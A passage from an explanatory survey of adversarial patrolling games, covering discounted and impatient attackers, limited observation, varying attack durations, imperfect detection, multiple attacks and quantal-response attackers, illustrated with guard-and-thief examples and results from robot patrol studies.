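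With discounting, the enter-when plans that make the undiscounted game finite are no longer enough, because the value of waiting for the patroller to reach a certain place depends on how long she takes to get there. *Infinite Horizon Adversarial Patrolling on Networks* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012) treats the problem as a stochastic game, which moves from state to state with probabilities that depend on the players' choices. The state is the patroller's location, and the game moves to a final state after the attack.

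Let W(i) be what the attacker can expect when he sees the patroller in place i. If an attack takes one turn and capture costs him nothing, then

W(i) ≥ v(j) × (1 − α(i, j)) for every target j

W(i) ≥ δ × Σ α(i, j) × W(j)

where v(j) is the value of target j and α(i, j) is the probability that she moves from i to j. The first line covers an attack now and the second covers a wait of one turn. The programme chooses the movement probabilities that make the sum of all the W(i) as small as possible, which pushes each W(i) down to the value of his best option. For one-turn attacks in a zero-sum game, a standard theorem guarantees that a memoryless patrol is good enough. It does not extend to longer attacks, as the line with d = 4 shows.

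The second line multiplies two unknowns, so this programme is non-linear too. The 2012 paper also gives a mixed-integer linear version, in which the patroller can use only a fixed set of probabilities, such as multiples of 0.1. This makes the products linear but introduces a small rounding error.

The patroller may also pay for each move, for example because one crossing needs a boat and another a helicopter. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because the attacker does not gain what she spends, and the programme needs whole-number variables to represent the attacker's choices. In tests with five targets, the attacker's gain rose gradually as moves became more expensive. The patroller's spending rose at first and then fell, presumably because some moves were no longer worth their cost.

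### What the experiments found

Most of the tests used one-turn attacks, δ = 0.95, free moves and random maps, with target values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At nine targets, the exact programme with whole-number variables took nearly 300 seconds, while the rounded linear one took under two seconds. The plain non-linear programme solved maps of 1,000 targets in under 200 seconds.

Longer attacks are much harder. With ten targets and attacks of three turns, the 2014 paper varied how many past moves the patroller could remember:

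| Moves remembered | Attacker's average gain | Average time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 0.48 | 7 seconds |
| 3 | 0.47 | 22 minutes |

Most of the benefit of memory therefore came with the second move.

These maps favour the patroller in that she starts at a base that connects directly to every target. On a sparse map, the attacker could usually take the most valuable target at once, so the tests would be of little use for studying waiting. *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026) addresses a similar problem with a drone that has to return to base to recharge. A fully informed attacker with a single attempt would strike before the drone had left its base, so the game continues after each attack for a fixed number of turns.

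Memory can matter even for one-turn attacks if the two sides differ in patience. Vorobeychik and colleagues give an example with two targets worth 1 each and a third place, worth nothing, that the patroller can enter but never leave. The attacker's discount factor is 0.9 and the patroller's is 0.1. Suppose she commits to choosing between the two targets by coin flip for six turns and then entering the third place for good. An immediate attack succeeds half the time, so it is worth 0.5 to the attacker. A certain success after six turns is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so he waits. The delay reduces her loss to 0.1⁶, or a millionth.

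A memoryless patroller cannot count turns, so she cannot postpone the bait in this way. In the paper's version, the patroller tosses a coin for two turns and the loss is 0.01. The paper states that a memoryless patrol loses at least 0.08, but this bound is too high, because a memoryless patroller who enters the third place one time in five and otherwise tosses the coin loses only about 0.02. This is still more than 0.01, so the conclusion that memory helps holds.

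### As the attacker becomes more patient

Suppose each turn has a 1% chance of an opening in which an attack is certain to succeed. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, waiting for that opening is worth 16% of the target's value to the attacker. At δ = 0.999 it is worth 91%, and at δ = 1 it is worth the full value, however rare the opening is. The patroller's starting place stops mattering as δ approaches 1, as long as she keeps returning to every place on her patrol.

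If the attacker can wait forever, every patrol on a sparse map can look equally bad. Vorobeychik and colleagues show this on a simplified map of Newark Bay and New York Harbor, where one boat guards several targets, attacks take one turn and the two best targets are worth 1 each. An infinitely patient attacker always gets 1, because he can wait until the boat has gone to one of them and then strike the other, so a boat that never leaves its base does as well as any other. If δ is 0.5, staying at base still loses 1, but going to either of the two targets with probability one half reduces the loss to ½.

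Vorobeychik and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming infinite patience can cause an arbitrarily large loss. But it grows that large only because they scale up the value of the targets, and in this example the loss is half of what an attack can take. The loss also depends on a tie, since all patrols lose 1 against the patient attacker. A planner could therefore choose the patrol that does best against impatient attackers without giving up any protection in the worst case.

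At δ = 1, the 2012 paper could compare its programme directly with Basilico and colleagues' 2009 algorithm. The newer programme limited the attacker to a lower gain, which Vorobeychik and colleagues attribute to unnecessary constraints in the older one. The gap narrowed as they added targets. On a sparse map with many targets, the patroller is eventually at least two moves from the best target, and a patient attacker attacks it then, whichever programme she uses.

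### When impatience changes the best patrol

When attacks take three turns, the back-and-forth walk on the line A–X–B does poorly even against an impatient attacker. If he watches the patroller, he can strike safely whenever she is at an end, so if he finds her in X, he has to wait only one turn. Against the coin-flip patrol, he escapes half the time if he strikes while she is at an end and a quarter of the time if she is in X. The table gives his average gain if he arrives at a random moment and each target is worth 1.

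| Value left after a wait of one turn | Back and forth | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The coin does better than the fixed walk in every row. The fixed walk would do better only if more than two thirds of attackers arrived while she was in X and waiting one turn lost them more than three quarters of the value.

The result can change if openings are rare. Suppose a museum has a gallery, where a theft takes three minutes, and a storehouse ten minutes' walk away, where the safe takes three hours to open. To both sides, the painting in the gallery is worth 1 and the contents of the safe are worth ½. If the guard never leaves the gallery, the thief empties the safe and she loses ½. If she walks to the storehouse and back once every three hours, she protects the safe completely but leaves the gallery empty for 20 minutes.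 A patient thief waits for her to leave, then takes the painting, so she loses 1.

Now suppose that in each minute the thief spends outside, there is a 5% chance that a passer-by scares him off for good. He arrives at a random time, and in 17 minutes out of every 180 he can start at once and finish before she returns. Otherwise he has to wait for her next departure, and he will probably have fled by then. He succeeds only about 20% of the time, so the walk is much better than staying put. It remains better as long as the chance of being scared off is above about 1.2% a minute.

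A deadline has the same effect. If nobody disturbs the thief but he can wait at most an hour, he succeeds 43% of the time against the guard who makes the walk. If he can wait an hour and a half, he succeeds 59% of the time, and the guard should stay in the gallery.

### Attackers who have to learn the patrol

Assuming that the attacker knows the odds means assuming he has had time to learn them. In *A Patrolling Game for Adversaries with Limited Observation Time* (2018), Asghar and Smith limit that time, and the patroller knows only the probability distribution of its length. The attacker counts her moves, estimates the odds of each move in her memoryless patrol, and works out his expected gain from each attack. Watching carries no penalty, so he uses all the time he has, then either attacks or gives up for good.

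The attacker subtracts from each estimated payoff a penalty proportional to its variance, which measures how far the estimate might be off, and attacks only if the result is still above zero. The patroller can therefore protect herself by making attacks unprofitable, or by making her odds so hard to estimate that a cautious attacker does not attack.

Asghar and Smith simulated 100 attackers against each of two patrols on a map of seven places. One patrol was the best they found against a fully informed attacker, and the other also took learning into account.

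| | Planned for full knowledge | Planned for limited learning |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who gave up | 1% | 67% |
| Average payoff to attackers who had to learn | 3.88 | 1.96 |
| Payoff to an attacker who knew the odds | 4.25 | 6.79 |

The second patrol halves the losses to attackers who have to learn, but does much worse if one of them already knows the odds.

On another map, with ten places, the second patrol lowered the attackers' average payoff by 13.7%, mostly because some attackers gave up. Asghar and Smith sorted the attackers into nine groups by caution and watching time. Everyone in three groups gave up against the second patrol, but attackers in five of the other six did better against it than against the patrol planned for full knowledge. The second patrol's success therefore depends on how cautious real attackers are, which the patroller has to guess.

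Keeping her odds secret may not help the patroller if the attacker is not cautious. On the line with three-turn attacks and equal targets, a thief who knows nothing about her odds can wait until she is at an end and then choose a target by tossing a coin. He escapes half the time whatever her odds are, the same as if she used her best patrol and he knew it.

Each look at the defender may also reduce the attacker's payoff. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) studies this in a checkpoint-style game without a map, where each look shows one deployment drawn independently according to the defender's probabilities. After each look, the attacker updates his beliefs and decides whether to look again. Each look changes his beliefs less than the one before, but the deduction stays the same, so there is a limit to how many times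 he will look. With five targets, payoffs between −10 and 10, and a deduction of 0.4 per look, this limit averaged 30 looks.

As each observation reduced the attacker's payoff by less, the best defence approached the one for a fully informed attacker. When the reduction was larger, the defender did better by guarding the most valuable target more heavily. To find this defence, she needs to know what the attacker believed before he started watching, and roughly how much each observation reduces his payoff. When An and colleagues let the defender overestimate this reduction, the defence lost some of its advantage but still did better than the one planned for a fully informed attacker.

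### Patrols that end

Real patrols come in shifts. In Vorobeychik, An and Tambe's *Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2012), the patrol returns to base at the end of its shift and the game starts again. The paper argues that an endless game still approximates this to any desired accuracy. This holds if the shift is long enough, because late attacks are discounted. At δ = 0.95, an attack that starts after 100 turns is worth at most 0.6% of the target's value, so ending the game there changes almost nothing. Without discounting, a late attack counts in full and this argument does not apply.

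Other models set an end date directly. Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2009), in *Optimizing Randomized Patrols*, require the attack to fall within a given time. The patroller then has a finite number of possible walks and the attacker a finite number of places and starting times, so a payoff table can describe the whole game, though the table may be enormous. An end date can also give the attacker information. In Lin's model, the attacker counts the patrollers during a shift to estimate how many are left. Lin proves that this advantage shrinks as the shift gets longer relative to the time the attacker can stay hidden. Simulations can impose a time limit too, as *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) does for attackers of robot patrols.

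### Whether to assume endless patience

No real attacker waits forever, but researchers usually defend the assumption that one does by saying it gives a lower bound on the protection. This is correct in a zero-sum game, because a patient, fully informed attacker can always copy the plan of one who has a deadline, loses by waiting or misjudges the odds.

The bound can still be a poor guide to which patrol to choose. At the harbour, it is the same for a patrol as for a boat at anchor. In the museum with the storehouse, the guard has the best bound if she stays in the gallery, where she loses ½. With the walk, she would lose only 0.2 against thieves whom passers-by can scare off, but 1 against a thief who can wait for as long as he likes. On these figures, the walk is better only if fewer than three thieves in eight are that patient. A planner with no idea of the proportion has good reason to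 choose the patrol with the best bound.

The bound can fail when the two sides value the targets differently. On the line with three-turn attacks, the thief with a buyer values A at 2 and B at 1, while the museum values A at 1 and B at 2. Against a patient thief, the guard turns towards A just under two times out of three. The thief strikes A while she is at an end of the line, and the museum loses about ⅓ on average.

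Suppose instead that the thief arrives while the guard is in X, and he has to strike at once. She now has two chances to reach either room before he finishes. He would escape from A one time in nine and from B four times in nine, so he expects about 0.22 from A and 0.44 from B. He therefore chooses B, and the museum loses about 0.89. A thief who could wait would do so if a turn's delay reduced the value to him by less than a third, and the museum would then lose much less than it does to the thief who can't wait.

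## What counts as an attack

In the basic model, one attacker makes one attempt. An attack on each target takes a fixed time that both players know. The attacker appears directly on his target, and the patroller always notices him if she visits the target during the attack. She loses a target completely or not at all, and she knows what each target is worth to him. Other models relax these assumptions, usually one at a time, and the 2012 solution method works much better for some of these changes than for others.

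### Intruders who have to walk in

In an appendix to the 2012 article, Basilico and colleagues model the intruder's walk to the target. He picks a path from an entrance to a target and sets off when the patroller reaches a place of his choice. He cannot change his plan on the way. The patroller catches him if they are in the same place in the same turn, whether he is still walking or already at the target.

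The capture probabilities need only a small change. At each step, the recursion drops the patroller's paths that meet the intruder at his position in that turn, instead of those that visit the target. (The last formula in the appendix lacks a "1 −", so it gives the probability that she misses him.) The larger problem is that the intruder's options are now pairs of a path and a place, so a building with many ways in needs many more constraints.

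Suppose the only entrance to the line A – X – B is in X, and an attack takes three turns once the thief reaches an end room. If he sets off while the guard is in an end room, she walks into X as he does and catches him. He therefore sets off while she is in X and enters as she leaves. If she chooses between the end rooms by tossing a fair coin, she still catches him half the time, because she gets one choice before he finishes.

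Whether the fixed walk works depends on whether people notice each other when they pass in a doorway. Under the model's rule they don't, even if the guard goes from B to X in the same turn as the thief goes from X to B. He can always slip into the room she is leaving, so walking back and forth catches nobody. If they did notice each other, the same walk would catch everybody. A thief heading for the room she is leaving would meet her on the way, and one heading for the other room would still be there when she arrived.

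Some of the article's shortcuts also stop working, such as the ban on waiting anywhere that is not a target. That ban is safe when thieves appear out of nowhere, but a guard standing still in X would catch every thief who has to come in that way, and the ban rules this out before the calculation begins.

### How long an attack lasts

Mellor and colleagues mention a 2013 version of the patrolling game in which the attack duration is random, with known odds for each location. The old method still works, because the capture probability is the average over the possible durations. Suppose that an attack on the line takes three or four turns with equal probability, and that the thief doesn't know which when he starts. The fixed walk catches him half the time, and the coin strategy catches him five times out of eight. The fixed walk is better only if more than two thirds of attacks take four turns.

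Other attackers decide for themselves how long to stay. Someone siphoning fuel from a tank gets more the longer he is there, and he can leave when he likes. Yang, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Patrol Scheduling Against Adversaries with Varying Attack Durations*, model this choice, and Yang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Patrol Security Game*, extend the work. The attacker collects an amount h for every turn he spends at a target. If the patroller arrives, he pays a penalty M and has to stop. The amount can change from turn to turn, but the main results assume that it stays constant. His expected gain in turn t of the attack is

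h × (probability that she has not arrived before turn t) − M × (probability that she arrives in turn t)

Suppose first that M is zero. Staying another turn can never hurt him, so he stays until she comes. His average total is then h times the average number of turns until she arrives, called the expected hitting time. An attacker who can see her chooses the target and the moment that make this product largest, so the best memoryless patrol makes that largest product as small as possible. Yang and colleagues describe finding this patrol in general as an open question.

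On the line, with h equal to 1 in both end rooms, the coin and the fixed walk do equally well. Under either patrol, a thief who strikes A as the guard leaves it has four turns on average. No patrol can limit him to less, because the guard spends at most a quarter of her turns in at least one of the end rooms. But the coin was far better when every attack took three turns.

A penalty makes random patrols useful again. Staying another turn is worth the risk to the thief only if the chance that the patroller arrives in that turn, given that she has not come yet, is below h/M. On a fixed walk this chance is zero until the turn when she is due, so the thief stays until just before then. A random patrol spreads the risk over more turns. The table shows the thief's gain on the line, after any penalty, and the amount he takes from the museum.

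| Penalty | Fixed walk: his gain | Fixed walk: museum's loss | Coin: his gain | Coin: museum's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

With a penalty of 4, the thief leaves after one turn if the guard tosses a coin. The guard can't do better, because walking from one end to the other takes her two turns. The middle row, where the penalty is 2, shows a problem with the model. Yang and colleagues treat the game as zero-sum, so the guard counts the thief's penalty as her own gain and prefers the coin. But this penalty is too small to drive the thief away, and he stays until she finds him. A museum that cares only about its losses would do better with the fixed walk.

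Yang and colleagues also consider attackers who see less. For an attacker who waits at his target and strikes as the patroller leaves, they replace the hitting time with the average time between visits. When every move takes one turn, she should then divide her time between the places in proportion to h, if the map allows it. But this average can be misleading here too, because staying put for a turn counts as a return.

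For an attacker who never sees the patroller, the papers claim that the best target is the one with the highest h, and that his gain is h times the Kemeny constant. The Kemeny constant is the average time she takes to reach a place drawn at random in proportion to how often she visits it. The claim does not hold in general. On the line with the coin, the constant is 2.5, but an attacker who strikes A at a random moment has 3.5 turns on average until she next arrives.

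With a penalty, the attacker's largest gain is not a convex function of the movement probabilities, so a solver can get stuck at a local optimum, as it could in the 2012 programme. Yang and colleagues instead use approximate methods that balance short gaps between visits against unpredictability. One method follows a short tour of all the targets but skips each stop with a fixed probability. Another, added in 2024, trains a neural network to produce short, varied tours.

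They tested these methods on 30 randomly placed sites and measured the attacker's payoff relative to a fixed tour. When h grew linearly with time and the penalty was 2.18, the payoff was about 0.25 against the neural network's tours and about 4 against a memoryless patrol designed to minimise the Kemeny constant, though that patrol was not built for growing payoffs. None of the new methods was best in every case. With 100 sites and no penalty, a patrol chosen only to be as random as possible, without regard to distance, gave the attacker about 175 times the payoff of the fixed tour.

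### Damage that grows until discovery

A fire or a leaking tank does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, and the attacker doesn't have to stay beside it. This is the case without a penalty, in which the attack always lasts until the patroller comes. Klaška and colleagues study it for patrols with any amount of memory, against an attacker who also sees the patroller's next move. Every attack does some damage before the patroller arrives, so no fixed route is perfect.

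Their example has the same map as the line, with damage of 1 per turn in A and 2 per turn in B.

- A patroller on a fixed route allows damage of at least 8, since the attacker strikes B when she will be away for four turns.
- The best memoryless patroller turns towards A about 30% of the time and limits the damage to 7.7.
- A patroller who always goes to B after A, but tosses a fair coin after B, limits it to 6.

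Memory therefore helps the patroller far more here than randomness alone. Klaška and colleagues prove that a best patrol exists and that patrols with finite memory can come arbitrarily close to it, as they can for attacks with a deadline.

The calculation changes more than the theory, because the old recursion ran for as many turns as the attack lasted and now there is no last turn. Klaška and colleagues instead solve a set of linear equations. For each place and memory state, the average time to reach the target is the time of the next move plus the average time from wherever that move leads. After computing these times for a given patrol, they improve the patrol by gradient descent.

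Each step took seconds at most on maps of up to 100 places, but the patrols got worse as the maps grew. On a model airport with 91 places, the patrols allowed 33% more damage on average than a simple tour of all the gates, and the best one allowed 20% more. The algorithm had settled on random patrols that no small change could improve. Kůr and colleagues later allowed a single map to contain both targets with a deadline and targets where the damage grows.

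### Visits that miss the attacker

A guard can visit a target during an attack and fail to notice it. In the 2021 model by Klaška and colleagues, each visit to a target reveals an attack there with probability β. The chance that the guard first detects the attack on her nth visit is (1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹ × β, and the capture probability adds up these chances over all the routes she might take before the attack ends. The 2012 recursion could also handle imperfect detection by keeping paths that visit the target in the sum, multiplied by 1 − β, instead of dropping them. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* also covers imperfect sensing for robots circling a perimeter, with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

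Imperfect detection takes away the certainty that made fixed routes attractive. On the line with four-turn attacks, walking back and forth catches every attacker if β is 1 but only 90% of them if β is 0.9. If the penalty for capture is a tenth of the target's value, a 90% chance of capture is just low enough to make an attack worthwhile.

Imperfect detection can also change which route is best. Suppose that attacks take six turns, that the guard notices a thief half the time, and that she may stand still in the end rooms. If she walks back and forth without stopping, a thief who attacks an end room as she leaves it meets her only once, so she catches him half the time. If she spends two turns in each end room, she always gets two chances and catches him three times out of four. If detection were certain, both routes would catch every thief.

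These figures assume that each look is independent of the last. If the curtain hides the thief completely, a second look finds nothing either.

### More than one attack

Klaška and colleagues note that in the basic model, the patrol that is best against one attack is still the best choice if the attacker can try again. They name two exceptions: when the patroller has to spend time dealing with an attack she has discovered, and when several attackers strike at the same time.

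The line with three-turn attacks shows how much the first exception can increase the guard's loss. Two thieves come one after the other, and the guard uses the coin. Each escapes half the time, so she loses 1 on average. If handing over a captured thief keeps her in the room for two turns, the second thief strikes the other room as soon as she catches the first. He always succeeds, because she needs four turns to get there. Her average loss rises to 1.25.

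*Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (De Nittis and Gatti, 2018) studies an attacker who can make a fixed number of attacks, at the same time or in sequence. Every target has an alarm that never fails, so the patroller waits in one place until one rings, and the hard part is deciding how she should respond. The enter-when method does not apply, because she now learns of each attack and can react to it.

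Sequential attacks can be worse for a guard than simultaneous ones. Suppose a corridor has a target at each end, four moves apart, and an attack takes four turns. A guard at one end can stop two simultaneous attacks, since she is already at one target and can reach the other just in time. Now suppose the attacker strikes only the far end first. If she stays, she loses that target. If she sets off, he strikes the end she has just left, and she can save only one of the two.

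The patroller may also do better by taking a detour. In one of De Nittis and Gatti's examples, the first alarm rings at a target three moves away, where an attack takes five turns. If she takes the shortest path, she can lose a target to a second attack elsewhere. If she takes a path of four moves, she still reaches the first target in time and stays close enough to protect the second.

When attacks are simultaneous, deciding whether the patroller can reach every attacked target in time is NP-hard, even on maps without loops. The difficulty comes from the number of attacks. If that number is fixed, De Nittis and Gatti's algorithm finds the best response in time that grows polynomially with the size of the map. For two attacks in sequence, the time grows with the fifth power of the number of places.

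The patroller also has to know how many attacks to expect. Suppose she is in X, where she may wait, and attacks take one turn. Target A is worth 0.99 and target B is worth 1. The alarm rings in A. If she expects a second attacker, she stays in X to protect B, because going to A would leave B open. If there is only one attacker, she has needlessly lost 0.99. De Nittis and Gatti prove that when targets are worth at most 1 each, expecting one attack too many or one too few can increase her loss by almost 1.

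The same paper also covers a patroller who does not know how many attacks to expect, and compares the value she preserves with what she would preserve if she knew. With ten attacks, no fixed rule for responding to alarms can guarantee more than a ninth of that value. On the family of maps analysed, a patroller who tosses a coin at each alarm to decide whether to respond preserves at least 22%. This advantage disappears as the number of attacks grows.

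### When the patroller misjudges the values

Yang and colleagues, Klaška and colleagues, and De Nittis and Gatti all assume that the attacker's gain is the patroller's loss. Without a penalty, this is the cautious choice, because if the patroller uses her own values and protects herself against the worst case, her guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants.

Planning for the worst case increases the museum's loss when the guard knows something about the thief. For example, the thief with a buyer values A at 2 and B at 1, the reverse of the museum's values. The table gives the museum's average loss against him on the line with three-turn attacks, both when the guard plans for him and when she plans for the worst case.

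| Patrol | Thief with a buyer | Thief who shares the museum's values |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for the buyer (towards A just under ⅔ of the time) | ⅓ | 4/3 |
| Planned for the worst case (towards A ⅓ of the time) | ⅔ | ⅔ |

If these are the only two kinds of thief, planning for the buyer pays only if more than two thirds of thieves have one.

A small error about what the thief values can greatly increase the museum's loss. The first patrol works because the thief just barely prefers A. Suppose the guard turns towards A 66% of the time, but A is worth only 1.9 times as much to the thief as B, not twice as much. He then prefers B, and the museum loses 1.32 instead of 0.34. The guard can protect against this error by turning towards A only 60% of the time. The thief then chooses A as long as it is worth more than 1.5 times as much to him as B, and the museum loses 0.4, which is only 0.06 more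 than the first patrol was meant to lose.

The penalty for capture needs a similar margin. The general-sum method treats all patrols that deter the attacker as equally good. With equal targets and a penalty of twice a target's value, the guard can turn towards A anywhere from one third to two thirds of the time. If she chooses two thirds and the penalty is really 1.9 times the value, he attacks B and succeeds two times out of three. If she tosses a fair coin, she deters him as long as the penalty is at least a target's value.

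## How well attackers choose when and where to strike

Even if the patroller knows exactly what the attacker wants, the attacker may choose a poor way to get it. To find his best reply, the attacker has to compare every pair of target and moment, then wait for the best moment. The line A – X – B has six pairs, but a map of 50 places with 15 targets has 750. Other models replace this calculation with a fixed habit, a tendency to make mistakes, or learning by observation.

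### Why plan for a perfect attacker

In a zero-sum game, it makes sense to plan for the attacker's best reply even if no real attacker would find it. On the line with three-turn attacks, when A is worth 1 and B is worth 2 to both sides, the guard's best memoryless patrol limits a perfect thief to ⅔ on average. If he strikes at the wrong moment, while she is in X, he gains only 4/9 from A or 2/9 from B. Since the museum loses at most ⅔ on average to any attack, it can't lose more to a thief who chooses by habit, at random or by mistake.

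This guarantee holds for any choice the thief makes, but it depends on his abilities. If he needs one turn instead of three, he can take the painting in B every time. The guarantee is also only an upper limit on the loss, and the guard can sometimes lose less against a poor opponent. If the thief strikes while she is at an end but picks the room by tossing a coin, she loses only ½ by always turning towards B. However, a perfect thief would then take A every time, and she would lose 1.

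### Attackers with fixed habits

The simplest attacker picks a place and a moment at random. A slightly smarter one strikes wherever the patroller has just left, which works well against a fixed tour but badly against a patroller who often turns back. Suppose the guard on the line remembers which end she came from and returns to it three times out of four. With three-turn attacks, she catches 75% of thieves who strike the end she has just left, compared with 50% if she chooses her direction by tossing a coin. A thief who noticed this pattern would strike the other end and escape 75% of the time.

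*Probabilistic Multiagent Patrolling* (Sak, Wainer and Goldenstein, 2008), an early simulation study, compared patrols against both habits and against a third attacker, who records the gaps between visits to his target. It used 500 generated maps of 80 to 100 places, with two, four or six patrollers. When a patroller leaves, the third attacker finds the past gap most like the latest one and looks up the length of the gap that followed. He reduces that figure according to how poorly one gap predicts the next, and strikes if the result is still longer than his attack.

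The table gives the results for two patrollers when an attack takes half as long as the shortest tour of the whole map.

| Attacker | Best patrol overall | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes at random | Each patroller repeats the shortest tour of her own part of the map | 91% |
| Strikes when a patroller leaves | Both repeat the shortest tour of the whole map | 50% |
| Keeps records | Both cover the whole map, choosing each round at random from a set of fairly short tours | 28% |

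No patrol was best against all three attackers. Random walks did poorly against each because they left places unvisited for too long. The percentages leave out simulations in which the attacker never struck, so they don't count the times a patrol kept the record-keeper from attacking.

### A program that learns while it watches

*Stochastic Patrolling in Adversarial Settings*, by Asghar and Smith, had already considered how an intruder could learn a randomised path and use what he learned. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, by Ward, Bott, York and Hunt, tests a program that does this against teams of simulated robots. It is one of five attackers in the study, all of which see where every robot is and how long each place has gone unvisited:

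- The random attacker strikes a random place at a random time.
- The deterministic attacker strikes the first place that it sees a robot leave.
- The probabilistic attacker, from earlier work by Ward and Hunt, estimates how likely an attack is to succeed in each situation and how likely that situation is to occur. It then chooses the situations in which it will strike.
- The neural-network attacker starts each test knowing nothing about the map or the robots.
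- The full-knowledge attacker can foresee everything, including random choices that the robots have not yet made. No real attacker could do this, so it serves only as an upper limit.

The neural network learns without attempting any attacks. If an attack takes 90 seconds, the program can tell which places it could have attacked successfully 90 seconds ago. It uses these results to predict which places are open to attack now, based on the robots' distances, their movements and the time since each place was last visited. It spends at least half of the available time learning. After that, once it estimates that the chance of an opening in the remaining time has fallen below 99.9%, it takes the first opening it predicts.

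The robots followed one of four strategies. Three are leading methods from regular patrolling. In DTAP, the robots divide up the work by auction. In CBLS, they learn where to go as they patrol. In ER, each robot predicts how long places will have gone without a visit. The fourth, RAND, is a simple baseline in which each robot picks its next stop at random from the neighbouring places, avoiding any that another robot has reported as its destination.

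Ward and colleagues ran each strategy on three maps with teams of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 robots, and recorded 50 hours of patrolling for each combination. They then tested the attackers on the recordings, with attacks lasting 30, 90 or 180 seconds and a time limit of 5, 20 or 60 minutes. The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over all the other conditions.

| Time limit | Random | Deterministic | Probabilistic | Neural network | Full knowledge |
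|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 53% | 37% | 47% | 60% | 94% |
| 20 minutes | 53% | 37% | 51% | 71% | 96% |
| 60 minutes | 52% | 38% | 56% | 76% | 97% |

Only the two learning attackers gained much from extra time. The neural network succeeded 91% of the time against one robot and 44% against twelve. Its success rate was 88% for 30-second attacks and 49% for three-minute ones, and it ranged from 62% to 74% across the three maps. The deterministic attacker did worse than the random one because some patrol strategies often send a robot straight back to the place it just left.

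The study counts an attacker who never strikes as having failed, just like one who gets caught, so attackers lose nothing by trying. It also treats all places as equally valuable. The results therefore measure how often a patrol leaves an opening, but not whether the patrol would deter a cautious thief.

### Why the random patrol did worst

RAND had the worst result against the neural network, as the breakdown by strategy shows.

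| Patrol | Random | Deterministic | Probabilistic | Neural network | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTAP | 42% | 57% | 41% | 64% | 86% |
| ER | 52% | 42% | 50% | 66% | 99% |
| CBLS | 57% | 25% | 58% | 71% | 99% |
| RAND | 60% | 25% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

RAND's main problem is poor coverage, so its results do not necessarily mean that unpredictability is useless. The first column shows that even an attacker who strikes at random beats RAND 60% of the time. Learning adds 14 percentage points, the same as against ER and CBLS and less than the 22 points it adds against DTAP. Ward and colleagues explain that RAND's robots can leave large parts of the map unvisited for a long time with no robot nearby, which both learning attackers could easily exploit. They conclude that patrols designed to defeat intelligent attackers must give some weight to coverage, even if this makes them more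 predictable.

An optimised random patrol already takes coverage into account. Basilico and colleagues' programme raises the lowest capture probability on the map, and a rarely visited place would lower it. RAND's robots choose between neighbouring places by a rule that does not depend on how long an attack takes or which places are hard to reach.

In the corridor A – Y – X – Z – B with five-turn attacks, a single robot following RAND would in effect toss a coin at each of the three inner places and catch one in eight of the attackers who strike at the worst moment for it. A robot that tosses a coin only in X also moves randomly, but it covers the corridor better and catches at least half.

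The full-knowledge attacker foresees every random choice, so its perfect record against RAND is not evidence against randomising either. On the line with three-turn attacks, it would always beat a patrol that moves by coin flip, while the best real attacker succeeds only half the time.

Ward and colleagues did not test an optimised random patrol, so their results do not show whether one would do better than DTAP. They note that almost all methods for optimising random patrols handle only a single defender and need a lot of computation in advance, which a change to the map would make useless.

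The researchers also tested the attackers on 25 recordings, each 20 minutes long, of three real wheeled robots patrolling an office using RAND. Nobody tried to break in during the recordings. With the full 20 minutes and 90-second attacks, the neural network succeeded in 84% of the recordings, the random attacker in 72% and the deterministic one in 44%. With 30-second attacks, the deterministic attacker succeeded in all of them and the neural network in 92%. These differences are small, since each recording accounts for four percentage points.

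When the neural network had five minutes to complete a three-minute attack, it did no better than the random attacker (36% each). It had to start within the first two minutes, before it could have learned how any three-minute attack would have ended.

### Attackers who make mistakes

People can also choose badly when they have all the information they need. The most common way to model this in security games is quantal response, in which the attacker is more likely to choose better options but does not always choose the best one. The probability that he chooses attack i is

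q(i) = exp(λ × U(i)) / Σ exp(λ × U(k))

where U(i) is his expected payoff from attack i and the sum runs over every attack k that he could choose. The number λ measures how reliably he chooses. At λ = 0, he picks every attack with equal probability. As λ grows, he comes closer to always giving the best reply. He makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. At λ = 5, he chooses the better of two attacks 73% of the time if their expected payoffs differ by 0.2, but only 52% of the time if they differ by 0.02.

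When the two sides value the targets differently, mistakes like these can remove the patroller's protection. The thief with a buyer values A at 2 and B at 1, the reverse of the museum's values. Suppose the guard knows this, attacks take three turns, and the thief always strikes while she is at an end of the line. His only possible mistake is then to choose the wrong room. The table gives the museum's average loss.

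| Patrol | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 50 | Thief who never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards A 66% of the time | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Towards A 52% of the time | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Towards A one third of the time | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first patrol is close to the best one against a perfect thief. He expects 0.68 from A and 0.66 from B, so he loses only 0.02 by choosing B by mistake, but the museum loses almost four times as much as it would from an attack on A. This patrol does better than the worst-case patrol in the last row only if λ is above about 35. The patrol in the middle row is best against a thief with λ = 5, and the museum gives up only 0.14 by using it if he turns out to be perfect.

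Planning for mistakes matters much less in the zero-sum game, where the thief shares the museum's values. If the thief has λ = 5, the best patrol reduces the average loss from 0.67 to 0.66.

### What people chose when they knew the odds

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues tested quantal response on people. In their online game, three guards protect eight gates, and the player chooses one gate to open. The screen shows the chance that each gate is guarded, the reward for opening it if it is unguarded, and the penalty for getting caught.

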